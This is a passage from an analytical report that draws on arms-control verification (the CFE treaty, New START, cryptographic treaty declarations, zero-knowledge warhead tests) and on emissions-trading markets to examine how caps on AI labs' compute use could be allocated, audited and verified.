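When the reduction period ended in November 1995, six former Soviet states had missed their targets. Azerbaijan exceeded its Tashkent quota of 220 armored combat vehicles by 615, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Yet the former Soviet states were under their combined limits in every category, and both groups were under their ceilings. Azerbaijan was in breach only because it had its own limit in addition to the group ceiling. The treaty's consultative body declared Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia noncompliant, but the treaty set no penalties, so the other parties could do little except complain, negotiate or withdraw.

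The treaty's regional limits also fit the new borders badly. Russia could keep only 700 tanks in active units in its northern and southern flank districts, out of a national limit of 6,400. Its defense minister demanded a change in 1993, and in 1996 the parties redrew the flank zone to include less Russian territory.

### The end of the treaty

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but their tanks still counted toward the eastern ceiling. Later that year, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the parties signed an adapted treaty with limits for individual countries. NATO states refused to ratify it because Russia had not kept its commitments to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova, so the adapted treaty never entered into force.

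Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, ending its data reports and inspections on Russian territory. It had complained that NATO's expansion could push the alliance over its limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this argument false, because the limits applied to the treaty's western group, which never included the newer NATO members. That reading of the treaty is correct, but it also means that the western ceiling no longer capped what NATO could hold. Any agreement that caps blocs of states or companies will have this weakness if members can change sides.

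Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on November 7, 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. NATO announced the same day that its members that were parties to the treaty would suspend it, and the US suspension took effect a month later. An article from the Austrian institute oiip (2025) calls the treaty defunct but suggests that its definitions and procedures could one day inform the terms of a ceasefire in Ukraine.

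### Five labs at 104

Suppose Labs A to D still use 30, 25, 20 and 12 million chip-hours, but Lab E's use rises from 8 million to 17 million, bringing the total to 104 million. If the agreement limits only the total, nobody can say which lab broke it, even after opening all the records. Only Lab E's use grew, but any of the others could also have prevented the breach by using 4 million less, and no rule required any particular lab to do so.

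The labs could share the penalty by cutting their use next quarter in proportion to what they used this quarter. Lab A would then give up about 1.15 million chip-hours and Lab E only 0.65 million. Lab E would have gained 9 million chip-hours and borne 16% of the penalty, so it would have good reason to do it again. Shared penalties can work when members can watch and restrain one another, but these labs keep their records secret.

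The European solution would give each lab a quota, such as the 32, 26, 21, 13 and 8 million suggested earlier. Lab E is then 9 million over its quota and the others are a combined 5 million under theirs, which accounts for the 4 million excess. Whenever the total exceeds the sum of the quotas, at least one lab must have exceeded its own and can be held responsible.

A total under the cap doesn't guarantee that every lab kept to its quota, however. If Lab E had used 12 million, the total would have been 99 million, but Lab E would still have been 4 million over, much like Azerbaijan in 1995. The agreement should treat that as a breach. Otherwise Lab E's compliance would depend on how much the other four used, which it cannot see when it plans its own work. (Tradable allowances, which a later section covers, also make each party answer for its own use, but let it buy more room.)

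European states knew one another's limits and holdings in great detail, but labs could manage with much less. Each lab could publish Pedersen commitments to its quota q_i and its use x_i. The labs would reveal only the combined random number for the quotas, so that anyone could check that the quotas add up to 100 million. Dividing a lab's two commitments gives a commitment to the difference:

$$\frac{g^{q_i}h^{s_i}}{g^{x_i}h^{r_i}} = g^{\,q_i-x_i}\,h^{\,s_i-r_i}$$

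A range proof can then show that this difference is not negative. Each lab would also need range proofs for its quota and its use, to rule out negative entries. Labs A to D would pass without revealing their quotas or their use. Lab E could not produce a valid proof, so an auditor would need to open only that lab's records. The labs would probably learn one another's quotas while negotiating them, but their actual use could stay private.

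Lab E could still pass by committing to a false figure. The treaty's inspectors could catch a comparable lie by counting the tanks at a base. But a verifier who counts Lab E's chips learns only the most computing they could have done in a quarter, not how many hours they ran.

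## Counting nuclear warheads without revealing them

Warheads are easier to count than chip-hours because a warhead is still there when an inspector arrives. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, relied on this. But nuclear states have more to hide about their warheads than European armies had about their tanks. A full list of warheads and their locations would help an enemy destroy them, and a close look at one warhead could reveal how to build one. Researchers have found ways for a state to commit to such a list without showing it, and for inspectors to recognize a warhead without learning its design. AI companies could commit to lists in much the same way, though they have little need for the warhead test.

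### What New START counted

The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The limit of 800 kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly load, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, but a bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. The treaty didn't limit stored warheads or shorter-range weapons. The US government thinks Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range warheads, as Perry and Zhukov (2025) note in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*.

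The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes a shared database of the weapons' numbers, types and locations, which the two governments updated twice a year. They also notified each other of changes between updates. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that it kept from production to dismantlement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked a missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape.

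The public learned much less. In March 2022, for example, both governments released updated figures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. These were national totals, and the governments shared most of the detail only with each other. AI companies might also accept a published total, but they would be least willing to show the individual entries to their rivals.

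Verification under New START broke down well before the treaty expired. Russia blocked inspections in August 2022, the United States declared Russia noncompliant in January 2023, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and suspending inspections.

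Since February 5, 2026, no treaty has limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States or Russia. Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. The presidents of all three countries met on November 19 but made no major breakthrough, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has over 600 warheads and the other two have over 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept a limit. An AI lab that is trying to catch up might object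 to a cap for the same reason.

### A sealed declaration

If a treaty collapses, a state cannot take back a database it has already handed over. According to Perry and Zhukov, the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces, but the treaty signed that November used open declarations instead.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a detailed scheme for North Korea. The United States had asked for a complete declaration of the country's nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and then reveal it one site at a time.

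The scheme uses a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to one short code, the root. Suppose a state has four sites. A real tree would use a standard hash function such as SHA-3, but a toy rule that combines two numbers into one is enough to show the steps:

$$H(x, y) = (x^2 + 5y) \bmod 1009$$

For each site, the state picks a random number x and combines it with the number of warheads y:

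| Site | Warheads | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 418 | 227 |
| 2 | 30 | 77 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 903 | 137 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 1000 |

It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

$$H(227, 25) = 195, \qquad H(137, 1000) = 562, \qquad H(195, 562) = 475$$

The state hands over only the root, 475. Months later, the inspectors ask about Site 4. The state reveals that the site has 8 warheads and that the random number was 256. It also gives the inspectors two hashes from the rest of the tree, 137 for Site 3 and 195 for Sites 1 and 2 together. The inspectors compute H(256, 8) = 1000, then H(137, 1000) = 562, then H(195, 562) = 475, which matches the root. They then go to the site and count the warheads.

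If the state had claimed 3 warheads instead of 8, the same steps would have given 859. A cheating state could use trial and error to find other numbers that also give 475 under the toy rule, but this is infeasible with a real hash function. Without the random numbers, the inspectors could work out the count at Site 3 by hashing 0 warheads, 1 warhead, 2 warheads and so on until the result matched the site's hash.

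Philippe, Glaser and Felten also use the tree to find omissions. They lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea and assign each point a leaf (a bottom entry of the tree). The country probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would be marked as having no site. If the United States suspects a place, it names the coordinates, and North Korea must open the leaf for that point and supply 18 hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 256 bits long. With an unordered list, North Korea would have to show every entry to prove that one site was not on it.

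North Korea could falsely record a location as empty in a leaf. But it would have committed to that entry before learning which places the United States suspected, and a special inspection could then prove the entry false. If the leaf does list a site, inspectors can wait to visit it. The scheme therefore gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the outset, at least if it thinks US intelligence might find what it leaves out, though it could still hide a site that nobody suspects.

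The entries can also have layers. The outer layer might give a site's type and location, along with a hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads, missiles, plutonium and uranium there. North Korea could open the outer layer early and keep the inner one closed until just before an inspection. It would also have to agree not to move weapons between sites, because otherwise it could restock a site just before opening its entry. Satellites could watch for such movements.

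Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggest that North Korea may prefer to choose the order in which its entries are opened, perhaps starting with sites already known. That might be the only politically acceptable arrangement, but it makes the early inspections weak evidence about the remaining entries, since a cheating state would open its true ones first. If the inspectors draw the sites at random, the sampling formula from the first section applies.

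Inspectors can't tell from the root of a plain hash tree, 475, that the four sites hold 50 warheads. They would have to open every leaf and add up the counts. The tree can instead use the Pedersen commitments from the Boston section. If each leaf holds one, and each branch stores the product of the commitments below it, the root contains a commitment to the total. The state can then prove that the total is under the cap without opening any commitment, as long as range proofs rule out negative entries. Inspectors who open a random leaf can also check the products on the path up to the root.

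### A passport for every warhead

The grid records the warheads at a single moment, but warheads move, break down and go in for repairs. Perry and Zhukov built a system that gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of entries that record its location, status, parts and handlers. Whenever something happens to a warhead, the owner sends the other country a commitment to a new entry, plus a zero-knowledge proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. For example, a warhead that leaves one base by train must arrive at the next within an agreed time. If a blizzard delays the train, the owner cannot produce the usual proof and must flag and explain an exception. At agreed intervals, each country can pick some of the other's commitments and demand to see selected fields.

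Each country distrusts the other's hash functions, so the system uses an American and a Russian one together, and a forger would have to break both. This makes the proofs slow to prepare. Each took about 37 minutes on an ordinary cloud server, though checking one took under 25 milliseconds. Perry and Zhukov estimate that a treaty with 10,000 updates a day would need about 22 gigabytes of storage over 30 years. Preparing the proofs at that rate would take roughly 260 such servers running around the clock, which a nuclear power could easily afford. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would greatly reduce the computation.

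The system would need an extra proof to enforce a cap, because each existing proof compares an entry only with the one before it and the design deliberately hides the number of warheads. An entry can also follow every rule and still be false. Perry and Zhukov expect the entries to be accurate because they would come from the databases that each country already uses to manage its own weapons, and a country that corrupted those would risk losing track of a warhead. That is a good reason not to falsify the databases carelessly, but a government could keep a few warheads out of the shared system and track them separately. AI labs similarly need accurate internal records to schedule jobs and pay their cloud bills, so auditors should ask for commitments to those records rather than to reports written for the auditor.

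### Is it really a warhead?

An inspector who counts covered objects on a missile has to assume that they are warheads. This assumption does little harm when a treaty limits deployed warheads, because a country that deployed fakes would only use up its own allowance. But when a treaty requires countries to dismantle warheads, a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

Radiation measurements can distinguish a real warhead from a fake, but they also reveal the warhead's design. The traditional solution is an *information barrier*, a sealed instrument that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why both sides find this hard to trust. The host fears that the instrument will leak the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged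 it to show green. More complicated electronics make both fears harder to dispel.

Even an instrument that works as claimed needs a standard for deciding whether an object is a warhead. It can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then a cheating host knows exactly which fakes will pass. It can instead compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This method is harder to fool, but it uses much more sensitive data.

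*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a comparison that never records the sensitive data. The inspectors place the warhead between a neutron source and a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with bubbles, in numbers chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

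Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles. Behind a thin part of the warhead, 400 neutrons would leave bubbles, so the host preloads that detector with 600. Behind a thick part, only 150 would, so the host preloads 850:

$$600 + 400 = 1000, \qquad 850 + 150 = 1000$$

The inspectors see about 1,000 bubbles in every detector and learn nothing about the shape, because they could have produced the same reading by exposing empty detectors with no warhead in the way. If a fake lets 550 neutrons through at the thin part, the detector there shows about 1,150 bubbles. Random variation in such counts is about √1000, or 32, so the excess of 150 is nearly five times the noise and the inspectors would reject the object.

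A cheating host could preload one set of detectors to match its fake. The inspectors therefore decide at the last moment which set goes with which object, and one of the objects is the template. With one fake and one template, a random assignment exposes the host half the time, and Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspectors' confidence at 95% after five rounds. Larger batches are more efficient. Suppose there are ten objects in a batch and a mismatched pair slips through 10% of the time. The host's best strategy is then to present nine fakes with nine matching sets, which works only if the inspectors happen to give the template the right set, or miss the mismatch:

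$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{9}{10} \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

A second independent round would reduce the chance of escape to under 4%.

### From simulations to Pantex

The 2014 results came from simulations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with real neutrons, using a pattern of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes in place of a warhead. They preloaded seven detectors and aimed for about 1,190 bubbles in each. The genuine pattern gave a flat reading, with deviations that chance would match or exceed 47% of the time. They also tested four fakes. For three of them, which had the cubes reversed or a steel cube added or removed, chance would produce deviations at least as large less than one time in a trillion. The fourth had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, and chance would match or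 exceed its deviation 1.3% of the time. A 5% threshold would catch that fake but also reject one genuine object in 20, so the researchers suggest a tighter standard or repeated tests.

Other groups have tried different physical methods. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed experimentally that a method based on neutron resonances can detect differences in isotopes as well as shape. But Marleau (2025) points out in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the Princeton detectors and the equipment in MIT's neutron resonance research both contain hidden physical information about the warhead. Inspectors therefore can't examine all of the equipment freely.

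Marleau's team at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, avoids preloading by putting two objects on opposite sides of a single detector and rotating a patterned mask around the detector. Wherever the mask blocks radiation on one side, it lets radiation through on the other, so the count stays constant if the objects are identical. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 laboratory trials in which false objects set off the alarm about as often as the models predicted.

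In August 2025, the Sandia team tested two systems at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The test objects were two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which had no high explosives or electrical parts but were much closer to real warheads than metal cubes are. The team reports that the systems could confirm a match and detect a difference. The match may have come from measuring one assembly twice, which the plan allowed if no identical pair was available.

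A deeper weakness of comparison methods is that a match shows only that the objects are alike, as *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) points out. If the template is an empty container, other empty containers will pass. Inspectors might pick the template from a deployed missile at short notice, but a suspicious inspector could still wonder whether the host had planted it there.

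Mistakes can also reveal secrets. If the Princeton neutron source failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the preloaded pattern and could work out the image from it. A slight misalignment would leak less, but the leaks could add up over many inspections. In ordinary cryptography, a party that suspects an error can repeat the protocol thousands of times with almost no effort, whereas a warhead measurement may take hours and a single failed one may permanently reveal secret information.

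### From warheads to chip-hours

A lab could use the North Korean grid with chips and hours in place of latitude and longitude. If Lab A has 15,000 chips and a quarter has about 2,190 hours, the tree would have about 33 million leaves, one for each chip in each hour. Each leaf would record the job the chip was running or that the chip was idle. The tree would be 25 levels deep, and opening a leaf would take 800 bytes of hashes. The lab would hand over the root at the end of the quarter or, better, a new root every day. An auditor would then draw chips and hours at random. Because every declared chip has a leaf for every hour, Lab A couldn't leave out a job without recording those hours as idle.

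Suppose the lab did so for 3 million of the 30 million chip-hours it used. A random draw would hit a false leaf about one time in 11, so 32 draws would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But each sampled hour would already be over, so the auditor would need a record from that hour that the lab could not have written itself, such as a power reading or, for declared work, enough data to rerun part of the job.

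The large number of chips is a difficulty for counting but makes sampling more useful. One hidden warhead could destroy a city, so a nuclear inspector wants to account for every one. An auditor who misses 100 of Lab A's chips has missed at most 219,000 chip-hours, which is tiny next to the 5 million of headroom. Unique identifiers should carry over well, since manufacturers already give chips serial numbers. A thief or a cheating lab can move a box of chips much more easily than a missile, though, and counting the tagged chips says nothing about untagged ones. (Nuclear inspectors have a closer parallel in their material balances, which a later section covers.)

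Another difference is that a warhead counts toward the limit whatever its owner plans to do with it. A share cap restricts capabilities research but not serving customers, and the same chip can do both in one day, so counting chips cannot enforce the cap. Comparing a chip with a template wouldn't help much either, since commercial chips are not secret and an inspector can usually look at one directly. A verifier could instead use attestation, which compares the software on the chip with an approved version. The Sandia panel's objection would then apply to the software, because a match shows only that the chip is running the approved program. Someone would still have to examine that program to be sure it can't also train a model.

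Letting the inspector choose at the last moment is probably the most useful part of the warhead test. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues think it is valuable with any kind of detector. In the Princeton protocol, the host builds more detectors than the inspection needs, and the inspector picks which to use and takes others home to test. Labs and auditors could do the same with the devices that monitor a data center. Both sides would distrust these devices, as they would an information barrier. The lab would worry that a device was leaking its code, and the auditor would worry that the lab had tampered with it. If they built 20 copies and the auditor chose ten at random to install, each side could take apart five of the rest. The test would be much weaker against a lab that could alter a device after installation, so the auditor would still need tamper-evident seals and occasional return visits.

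## Emissions trading and tradable compute permits

Power plant emissions, like chip-hours, cannot be measured directly after the fact, so emissions regulators have to rely on records made at the time. Since the 1990s they have learned a good deal about how companies falsify these records and how to make falsification harder. But the regulators see every plant's figures, and in the EU and the United States the public does too. Emissions markets therefore provide good evidence about how to get honest measurements, but almost no evidence that anyone can check a cap while the data stay private.

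### A year in the EU system

The EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, caps the greenhouse gases from power plants, factories, flights and, more recently, ships. Companies receive allowances for free, or buy them at auction or from one another. A company must surrender one allowance for every ton of CO₂ it emits (Irish EPA, *ETS Monitoring, reporting and verification*).

Before the year begins, each plant writes a monitoring plan setting out how it will measure its emissions, which the national regulator must approve. Most plants calculate their CO₂ from the fuel they burn. If a ton of a certain coal produces 2.4 tons of CO₂, a plant that burns 100,000 tons of it emits 240,000 tons. By March 31 of the following year, the plant submits a report that an accredited verifier has checked, and by September 30 it surrenders its allowances, according to the European Commission's *Explore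 the basics of the EU ETS*. The regulator can also make spot checks and set the emissions figure itself instead of accepting the report, according to the European Commission's guide for plant operators (2022). A separate national body accredits the verifiers and monitors their work.

A company that surrenders too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each ton of emissions not covered. It still owes the missing allowances, and the authorities publish its name. Because the penalty is based on the emissions in the verified report, it also gives a company that is short of allowances a reason to understate its emissions, which the verifier has to prevent.

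AI labs could copy the approved monitoring plan fairly easily. The plan would settle in advance whether, for example, a lab must count the chips that a cloud company uses to run the lab's models for the cloud company's own customers. This matters because, after the quarter ends, each lab knows which answer would put it under its limit.

The labs would be much less willing to copy the way emissions trading publishes its results. The EU's public log shows every installation's verified emissions each year, which lets people other than the verifier check them. A rival, a journalist or an environmental group can compare a steelworks' figure with its output or with similar steelworks elsewhere. The log withholds the details of individual trades for three years.

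### Monitors in the smokestack

The US Acid Rain Program, which began limiting sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1995, requires most plants to have smokestack monitors that record emissions every hour, and the government publishes the readings. Fuel records alone wouldn't be enough, because emissions also depend on whether a plant's scrubber, which can remove most of the sulfur from the exhaust, is working.

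A plant might switch off its monitor when its emissions are high. The program discourages this by filling gaps in the data with figures that get worse for the plant as its monitor becomes less reliable. If the monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the plant may fill a gap of up to a day with the average of the readings from the hours just before and after it. For a longer gap, it generally has to use a value near the top of its recent readings. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must assume the highest concentration it could have emitted.

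The same rule would suit chips well because the worst case, in which every chip runs the whole time, is easy to calculate. Lab A's 15,000 chips could supply about 32.9 million chip-hours in a quarter, of which it uses 30 million. If it loses its records for a tenth of the quarter, the verifier would count the full 3.3 million chip-hours its chips could have supplied in that time. The lab probably used about 3 million, so an honest accident would add only about 0.3 million to its total, and a dishonest lab would gain nothing by deleting records. Under a cap on training alone, the verifier would have to count all the missing hours as training, which would be much harsher on a lab that mostly serves customers. In either case, the verifier has to know how many chips the lab has.

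### A surprising total and doctored coal

When the EU started its emissions trading system, it didn't know how much its plants emitted. Governments set the initial caps from estimates, many based on figures from the companies that would receive the allowances. In April 2006 an allowance cost about €30. Then the first verified reports showed that plants had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted, and the price fell by more than half within weeks. Companies couldn't save these early allowances for later trading periods, and by the end of 2007 the allowances were almost worthless.

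Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, recalls that critics declared the carbon market dead, but regulators tightened its cap. He says covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47%, though the cap is not the only cause. An AI agreement could avoid starting with too loose a cap by measuring the labs' use for a year before setting a limit. It would also have to account for the information that prices reveal, because if allowances cost almost nothing, every lab can infer that total use is comfortably under the cap, even if nobody has published the total.

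China's national carbon market had a worse problem, because some of its reports were false. The market opened in July 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies. In March 2022 the environment ministry accused four consulting and testing firms of misconduct that included forged test reports and fake coal samples. The market's own rules had given plants a motive. A plant that had not tested its coal had to assume a high carbon content, so it could lower its reported emissions by inventing a test. The rule resembles the American one for missing data, but an American plant would have to tamper with a monitor that technicians regularly test, while a Chinese plant needed only a piece of paper. Before an AI agreement punishes labs for missing records, it should make sure that the labs can't easily forge them. (A regulator who trusts none of the reports could instead penalize everyone when a measured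 total is too high, which the section on the ozone treaty discusses.)

### Who pays the auditor?

In most of these systems, the company picks and pays the verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

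The trial covered 473 plants over two years and moved about half of them to a new system, in which the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

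The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

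Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The reform did little for completeness. About 70% of the plants in the new system submitted an audit each year, close to the rate under the old one.

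These results matter for AI because Lifland and others want third-party auditors to check how companies use their compute. A group of labs could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. A second auditor cannot go back and watch the chips. But if the lab has kept the right data, the auditor can rerun part of the same job, whereas the engineering colleges could only measure a plant's pollution on a different day.

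### The particulate market in Surat

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in the same state, run with the regulator in the city of Surat, of the world's first market for particulate pollution. The trial covered 318 plants that burned coal or a similar fuel, most of them textile makers. All of them had to install continuous monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the existing rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in the exhaust and relied on occasional inspections.

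Each permit covered one kilogram and expired after a compliance period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave away 80% of the permits in proportion to the capacity of each plant's boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction. Capacity is a good basis because a plant can't easily exaggerate it. The cap started at 280 tons a month, but the regulator soon learned from the monitors that this was too loose and lowered it in steps to 170. Missing data counted against a plant at a rate that rose with the share missing. Each plant also paid a deposit, usually 200,000 rupees, from which the regulator could deduct fines. The fine for each kilogram not covered by a permit was twice the highest price the market allowed.

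Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the trial, 66% of plants met the concentration limits, though the two figures measure compliance with different rules. Particulate emissions were 20 to 30% lower than in the control group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. They estimate that the market made it 11% cheaper to reach a given level of emissions. According to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighboring Maharashtra is developing one for sulfur dioxide.

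In an experiment before the Surat trial, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution, because the regulator could penalize a plant only on the basis of samples that inspectors took in person. An AI agreement should therefore state in advance that a reading from a chip or a power meter is enough to prove a violation. The Surat regulator also promised to sell unlimited extra permits at 100 rupees each. Bids averaged about 13 rupees in the first period, so the promise did no harm, but emissions could have exceeded the cap if permits had become scarce. States that adopt a compute cap because they fear a catastrophe would probably not want to sell exemptions from it.

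### Permits for compute

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference (running finished models), because they worry that a cap on training would hold back research. They start from two formulas that emissions markets use to give out free allowances. The first is called grandfathering:

$$A_i = \gamma \times H_i$$

Company i gets a fraction γ of its historical emissions H_i. If γ were 0.9, the five labs, which used 95 million chip-hours, would get 85.5 million between them. A company that sees the rule coming can raise its historical use on purpose. Bornstein and Bedi prefer the other formula, benchmarking:

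$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

For a steel company, O_i is its output, B is the emissions that a fairly efficient producer would cause per ton of steel, and C_i is an adjustment that is normally 1. In the AI version, O_i is the number of operations the company uses for inference and B is a benchmark for the power each operation needs. The result is an allowance of power, which a company can save or trade. If a company needs E_i of power per operation, it can perform

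$$F_i = \frac{A_i}{E_i} = O_i \times C_i \times \frac{B}{E_i}$$

operations without buying anything. An efficient company therefore gets more than it needs and can sell the rest.

As written, the formula doesn't cap the total, because each company's allowance grows with its own use. Suppose Lab A used 30 million units of inference and needs 10% less power per unit than the benchmark. Its allowance covers 30/0.9, or 33.3 million units. If it uses all of that and the benchmark stays the same, its next allowance covers 37 million. A regulator could fix the total in advance and scale each company's allowance to fit, but the proposal has no such step. It relies on the benchmark falling as companies become more efficient.

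Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use fewer operations anyway. In their model, a company that uses x operations loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance and pays a for each operation. Its best choice is

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

If it can also sell unused operations at a price b, every operation it uses costs it a sale as well, and the best choice becomes

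$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The proof is correct, but it covers a single year and takes the price as given. Over several years, a company that cuts its use also gets fewer allowances in later years, which weakens its incentive to cut. If the regulator hands out more allowances than companies want, the price can fall to zero, as it nearly did in Europe, and use then returns to 10.

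The proposal also does not specify who would measure O_i and E_i, or how. A company would have to report both its operations and the power they used, and it would gain by overstating O_i when the regulator allocates allowances and understating it when the regulator works out what the company owes. Because training is exempt and often runs on the same chips as inference, the company could also record some of its inference as training. Under a cap on training, it would instead have an incentive to record training as inference.

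Christoph takes that other approach. A regulator would cap the compute available for "high-stakes" training runs, and each developer would need permits for its share. The number of permits would depend on a risk multiplier m_i, based on independent evaluations of the developer's safeguards:

$$\text{permits} = m_i \times \text{compute}$$

A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 20 million permits for a run of 25 million chip-hours, while one with a multiplier of 1.2 would need 30 million. Developers would save money by making their models safer. But the cap would limit risk-weighted compute, not total compute, so if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 100 million permits would allow 125 million chip-hours. A lot of money would also depend on the evaluators' judgments, and in Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited underreported pollution.

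Christoph is optimistic that a regulator could verify compute much as it verifies smokestack emissions, noting that cloud providers already track usage to the chip-hour. Bills are good evidence when one company rents chips from another, because each company keeps its own record and the two have opposite interests in the size of the bill. Bills are much weaker evidence when a lab owns its chips or when the two companies have reason to collude. A smokestack monitor produces useful evidence because regulators specify the device, test it and penalize gaps in its data, and nobody yet does this for chips. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a large run into pieces too small to need permits.

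He would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits catch a lie with probability p, the fine has to exceed the gain from lying divided by p. Suppose a permit for one chip-hour costs $1 and a lab hides a data center that used 6 million chip-hours. The lab saves $6 million, so if audits have a 20% chance of catching it, the fine must be more than $30 million. The lab might also value the secret chip-hours at far more than the permit price, particularly if they would help it overtake a rival.

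A third proposal, the Plan A scenario from the first section, would require permits to build hardware. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend the plan as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that such permits make evasion harder, since a company has to pay before it builds. The verifier would also need less private data, because it would count new chips without needing to know how they are used.

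However, capacity is a crude measure of use. Greenstone and colleagues describe an earlier particulate market in Chile that regulated the size of boilers because monitors at the time were not good enough to measure emissions. A plant got no credit for cleaning its exhaust or switching to a better fuel, and the market eventually shut down. Similarly, a lab would get no credit under a limit on hardware for keeping its chips idle or using them only for customers.

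### A trade between two labs

Suppose the five labs turn their quotas into tradable allowances. Lab E wants to use 10 million but has only 8 million allowances, while Lab A expects to have 2 million left over. Lab E buys them for $1 each. At the end of the quarter, each lab surrenders one allowance for every chip-hour it used (all quantities are in millions):

| Lab | Issued | After the trade | Surrendered | Left over |
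|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 26 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| C | 21 | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 97 | 3 |

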